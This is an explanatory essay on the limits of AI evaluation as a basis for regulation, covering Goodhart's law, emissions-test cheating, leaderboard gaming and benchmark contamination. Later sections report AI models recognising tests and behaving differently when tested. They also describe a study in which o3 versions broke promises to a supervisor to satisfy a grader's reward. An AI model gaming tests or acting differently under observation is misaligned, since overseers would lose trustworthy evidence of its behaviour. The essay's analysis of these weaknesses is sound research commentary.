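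METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This reason will weaken as models improve. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

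This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion, even with a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had written the threshold itself, and had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk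 report. The changes may have been improvements, but a company that can change its own thresholds has considerable control over what the measurements mean.

### What is getting better

NIST has spent 2026 turning parts of the US centre's list into guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by the end of March on a draft guide, and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The guide would be voluntary for developers.

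NIST has also published statistical work that, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar, unseen questions. Regulators usually care about the unseen questions, and the margins in the examples above apply to those. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. Correctly specified mixed models can describe the uncertainty more precisely and reveal odd items in a benchmark.

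Academic researchers are also borrowing standard checks from psychology. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether tests of the same ability give similar results) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different abilities give different results). If a "reasoning" test and a "safety" test rank every model in the same order, at least one may be measuring something else, such as general ability.

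NIST's draft guide to uplift studies, released on 24 November with comments open until 22 February, covers the missing baseline of how people perform without AI. Uplift studies come closer than an exam to measuring what a rule about dangerous help is meant to address, but they need many participants. If 20 per cent of a 50-person control group completes a task, and 30 per cent of a 50-person group with AI does, the apparent uplift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. The AI might therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Recruiting and supervising several hundred amateurs takes time, and developers may release a better model before the study ends.

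### Choosing a measure is already a decision

Better statistics can't settle what a test ought to measure. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that whoever defines a measure of something like fairness has already made a governing decision, often without noticing. Her example is a hiring tool that estimates "employee quality". If its designers use average salary over the past three years, the tool will treat women and minorities who were underpaid as worse employees, even if it measures past salary perfectly.

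Whether a lending decision is fair can depend on how fairness is defined. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 90. This is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because the bank makes no mistakes in either group. It is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates, because the bank approves A twice as often as B. To approve 45 people from each group, it would have to reject 15 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in B who won't. Measurement can't show which definition is right, and the choice determines who gets a loan.

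Tests of dangerous abilities involve similar choices. An uplift study could recruit school leavers or biology graduates, and give them a day or three months. Each version might be accurate, and they could still give different answers about whether the model is dangerous. Jacobs adds that a measure can change the world it describes. Once an official test certifies a system as "fair" or "safe", people may stop looking for the harms that the test left out.

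Once someone has chosen the school leavers and the three months, the result can be right or wrong, and a careful tester will get closer to the truth than a careless one, so measurement isn't merely political. The objection is to treating the initial choice as technical too.

### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that such choices attract so little opposition because people describe AI evaluations in the language of formal standards, which gives them an authority they haven't earned. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization has voting procedures, rules about which interests take part, and ways of handling objections. In other industries, experts and affected groups usually agree on a standard before evaluators check whether a product meets it. AI teams often release evaluations without any of this,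 and people still treat a good score as if it showed that the product met a standard.

The companies that sell AI are among the main designers of the tests used to measure it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that by creating tests for bias, child safety or election misinformation, firms present themselves as experts in those subjects and push aside people who have worked on them for decades. Because there are many tests and little agreement about which to use, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

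A recent government-backed test shows why this is hard to avoid. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with the US centre and meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has relevant skills, but it also sells data to AI developers, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. These ties do not mean that DualChem is a bad test.

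Abdu and Jacobs base their case on a close reading of speeches, company websites and policy documents, and they sometimes draw strong conclusions from them. They cite Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the science of testing AI "in its infancy" and asked for money to improve it. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the money so that "a testing and auditing regime" will work. They concede that industry has often captured formal standards, so copying the procedures of standards bodies would not be enough. They want governments to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to give the public a real part in both.

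### What advocates can answer

One reply is that companies' influence is a reason to spend more public money on measurement, because an agency that can't write its own tests has to use someone else's. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. This will give the government results in those areas that don't come from developers.

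Another reply is that people can argue with an explicit measure. If an agency publishes its definition of fairness, a lender or a civil rights group can show what the definition leaves out, which they can't do with an official's private impression. Jacobs largely agrees, since she calls measurement a form of governance in order to bring its assumptions into the open.

These replies conflict somewhat. NIST keeps its data private partly because developers could otherwise train on it, but critics can't examine questions they haven't seen. An agency can publish its definitions, scoring method and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret. That would let outsiders contest most of the important choices, though not the quality of every question.

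AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason not to upset their clients. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal body to reduce developers' control over private testing. The body would accredit auditors, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to developers. It would leave the testing to private auditors, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

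Some experimental evidence supports assigning auditors this way. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody knows how much random assignment did by itself.

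Auditors in Gujarat also knew what to measure, because the law set limits on particular pollutants. If an AI test is invalid, its results will mean very little even when an independent auditor reports them honestly. If the scheme is voluntary, the least careful developers may stay out unless customers, insurers or lawmakers give them a reason to join.

### Measuring the governing

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants governments to measure their own AI governance better. Its report *Measuring Up* finds little evidence about whether AI governance achieves its aims, according to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. Officials tend to check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment, but seldom whether doing so reduced harm. A hospital could complete every form and still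 use a system that misdiagnoses patients.

The institute wants clearer definitions of success, shared metrics, independent audits and continuous monitoring. It calls measuring AI governance "inherently political" because the choice of what to count reflects what a society values. It wants the public and experts from several fields to help make that choice. The institute has not asked governments to wait for these improvements before regulating. In July, it called for a dedicated British regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

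## What happens to a measure once rules and reputations depend on it?

The audits and metrics that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants would give officials better information about AI governance, but they would also give organisations new numbers to aim at. A test that is valid while nobody cares about the result can stop being valid once a sale or a licence depends on it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart met this problem at the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, people's incomes and interest rates, and used this to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending. The limits ended in 1971, banks began to compete hard for deposits, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Other central banks had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the breakdown often seemed worst for whichever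 measure of money a country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed "Goodhart's law", which says that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Most people now quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his own remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The law doesn't specify how quickly a measure gets worse or whether anything can slow the decline, and both matter for AI tests.

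Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- **Selection on noise.** Whoever picks the highest score picks partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extreme values.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and a safety test that worked on weak models may fail on one that can recognise the test.
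- **Broken causal links.** Someone changes the score without changing what it is supposed to reflect. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has taught them nothing. A developer who trains a model to refuse the exact requests in a safety test may not have made it refuse similar ones.
- **Deliberate gaming.** People with aims of their own learn what the regulator measures and adapt to it.

### How much is a high score worth?

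Selection on noise is the easiest mechanism to calculate. Suppose a regulator gives every model a score S, which is its true safety T plus an error E. T and E are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so a model of average safety has T = 0. For a model with the score s,

expected T = s × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

The fraction is Var(T) / Var(S), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in safety. It is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of T from S. That slope is Cov(T, S) / Var(S), and Cov(T, S) equals Var(T) because the error is independent of T.

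If both variances are 1, a model that scores 3 has an expected true safety of 1.5. If developers then tune their models to the test, some more successfully than others, and Var(E) rises to 3, the same score implies an expected true safety of only 0.75. The chance that a model with that score is less safe than average rises from about 2 per cent to about 19 per cent. About four times as many models will score 3 or more, though none has become safer.

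A regulator who knew the variances of the true value T and the noise could correct for this by marking down high scores, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats selection on noise as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter. But nobody can observe T directly, so nobody knows how far to mark the scores down.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways too. It keeps the average error at zero, but tuning usually raises all scores. If tuning added one point to every score and left both variances at 1, a score of 3 would imply a true safety of 1 rather than 1.5. The developers with the least safe models may also tune the hardest, in which case the error would no longer be independent of safety. The calculation also assumes normally distributed errors, so a higher score always means higher expected safety and choosing the top scorer never does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's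 law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this result depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can worsen performance on the true goal.

### What happened to car tests

Advocates of measurement cite fuel-economy testing as a success, and cars offer a long record of what happens when a lot of money depends on a laboratory test. Volkswagen cheated by installing software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to *Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015. The agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of vehicles sold with such software at about 590,000.

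Volkswagen had designed the software to pass the official test, so the test could not expose it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

Europe's official carbon dioxide figures for cars became less accurate more gradually, and carmakers could legally cause much of the error by preparing their cars to suit the test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an ICCT report, compares the official figures with emissions on the road. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 per cent more than their official figures, and by 2016 the gap had reached about 37 per cent. The EU began introducing a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. On-board monitors showed a gap of 18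 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. Estimates from drivers' fuel logs are lower, at 11 to 12 per cent, but are also rising slowly.

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official emissions figure, mainly because the test assumes people drive them on electricity far more than they do. The assumption is a mistake rather than a deliberate trick, but carmakers now benefit from it. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction planned for 2027.

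The tests still achieved something. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent, and their emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Most of the real fall came from electric cars, which the EU's targets probably encouraged carmakers to sell. For cars with combustion engines, the official average fell by 16 per cent but the real one fell by only 1 per cent.

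Nitrogen oxides are a better example of measurement working. Emissions from new diesel cars rose for years while the legal limits tightened. Then the EU added tests on real roads, which finally brought diesel cars into line with the requirements, according to TU Dresden (2025), whose researchers measured passing cars with roadside sensors.

Goodhart's law therefore held for cars, but the tests lost only some of their value. Regulators could repair them because someone also measured exhaust emissions in normal driving. AI regulators have much less to compare their tests with, since monitoring of AI systems in use is still immature.

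### Leaderboards and leaked questions

AI developers have commercial reasons to chase high scores even where no law mentions them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. The paper found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

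To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. With that margin, a company that entered 27 equally good versions could expect the highest score to be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

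They also trained a small model on varying amounts of data from the Arena. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test made of Arena questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent, so the improvement did not carry over to that broader test.

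Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the site's organisers disputed parts of the study. An AI model, rather than human voters, determined the win rates in the training experiment. The result with the two identical copies is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on assumptions about anyone's motives.

Developers can also inflate scores by accident, because the internet text they train models on includes published benchmarks. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data, and reports on Meta's Llama 2 describe similar contamination, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) recount in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. A model that can solve 60 per cent of new questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, will score 68 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). It would appear to lead an equally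 capable, uncontaminated model by 8 points, but that lead would disappear on new questions.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may recognise one from its input without anyone intending it to. This is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85 per cent of its test runs as tests.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and broke a rule 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognised 85 per cent of tests, testers would measure a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, while the rate in ordinary use would be 10 per cent. Running the test more often would not correct this error, but it would make testers more confident in the result.

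*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between the coding style users preferred and the one its grader preferred. The model treated the choice as a test and chose the users' style, so it looked better than it might have otherwise. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it can't show how often this happens.

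The study, by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, is mainly about an earlier stage, when a model is still in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program) scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The developer hopes the model learns to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave identically and get the same scores.

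To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

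| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, models on average also increasingly chose what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted, though the strength of the trend varied by test. None of these versions had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used, but they suggest that training against a score can itself produce a model that follows the score. A regulator who looked only at tests in which the grader rewards what the developer wants would miss this.

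### When the score decides

Benchmark-driven governance is oversight in which test scores largely determine what counts as safe, compliant or good. A 2022 Virginia law comes close. It lets local police use face recognition software only if the algorithm has achieved at least 98 per cent true positives on a relevant dataset in a NIST test and performed similarly across demographic groups. True positives are correct matches between photos of the same person. The 98 per cent rule by itself doesn't limit false matches, so a program that declared every pair of photos a match would score 100 per cent. NIST reports false matches as well as missed ones, but a buyer who checks only the number in the statute could overlook them.

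The EU's AI Act relies on scores less directly. It requires standardised evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models and lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding which models belong in that group. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must state how accurate their systems are and by what metric. But the Act also requires incident reports and monitoring after sale, so a good score alone doesn't make a company compliant. Scores could still come to matter more than lawmakers intended, because a standard test result is the easiest evidence of compliance for a company to produce and for an official to check.

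Gasser and colleagues call this a "measurement trap". They argue that AI tests are part of the system they are supposed to evaluate, because the competition that shapes the models also shapes the tests. They think better benchmarks delay the tests' decay but can't prevent it, so oversight bodies should expect it and learn from it.

They overstate how automatic the process is. They write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on, but testing a model doesn't normally change it. Its parameters change when its developer trains it again, and the developer decides whether to use the test results. Rules could therefore limit what developers train on and how often they submit a model. Their wider argument still holds, because developers have strong reasons to use any score that customers or regulators care about.

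One of their remedies is to use several measures as checks on one another, and to report the results separately so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. This helps less if the tests share a weakness. In the worked example, a score of 3 implied a true value of only 0.75 after tuning. If a regulator averaged three tests of the same quality with independent errors, the error variance would fall from 3 back to 1, and an average score of 3 would again imply 1.5. But if the model detected that all three were tests and behaved better in each, the errors would be shared and the extra tests would add little.

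Gasser and colleagues also want every major benchmark to lapse unless someone shows that it still works. This would stop officials from relying on a test out of habit, but a law would have to specify what happens when one lapses. If the old test stays in force until a new one is ready, companies that do well on it have a reason to delay the replacement. If approvals stop until then, officials will be under pressure to renew a test they no longer trust.

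Finally, they want a standing review of the measures. Warning signs would include a sudden rush of near-perfect scores, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. The second sign can only be spotted with good data on real use. European car regulators now have such data, and EU law requires the European Commission to work out how to tighten a carmaker's future targets if the gap between its cars' laboratory and road results grows. A carmaker would then gain less from a flattering test result. Nobody could write the same rule for AI yet, because there is no agreed measure of the harm a model does in use.

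### Hidden tests

Measurement scientists can reply that keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly slows the decay. NIST's July programme, which is voluntary for developers, takes this approach by grading models on data that only NIST holds. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme starts with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will add very few others in its first phase. The programme is too new and too narrow to show whether hidden data would protect a test of dangerous abilities.

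Keeping test questions secret works well against memorisation, but less well against the other problems. A company that can submit 27 versions and publish the best score will benefit from luck even if it never sees a question. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, and the same rules would suit a government test. They also found that 7.3 per cent of the Arena's prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January, even though visitors wrote new questions every day. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

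When a test is secret, outsiders can't check it. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts this trade-off because audits may need private questions to prevent cheating, and argues that imperfect evaluations are still far better than making policy without evidence. But a hidden test can be wrong as well as unfair. Gasser and colleagues cite the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The contractor had tested the mirror with a faulty instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Astronomers discovered the error within weeks because the pictures were blurred, but an error in a secret AI test might go unnoticed for much longer.

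Secret tests also require people to trust whoever runs them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classifies both Chatbot Arena and Scale AI's leaderboard as private evaluation because their operators hide some or all of the process. Chatbot Arena's operators hid a testing policy that favoured a few large companies, and outsiders had to collect data for months to document it.

Giving each test an expiry date could reduce these drawbacks. An agency could publish a test's questions when it retires the test, and let a few independent reviewers see the current questions in confidence. Critics could then find mistakes in the old questions and press for better new ones. But by then, companies would already have relied on the old scores to release models.
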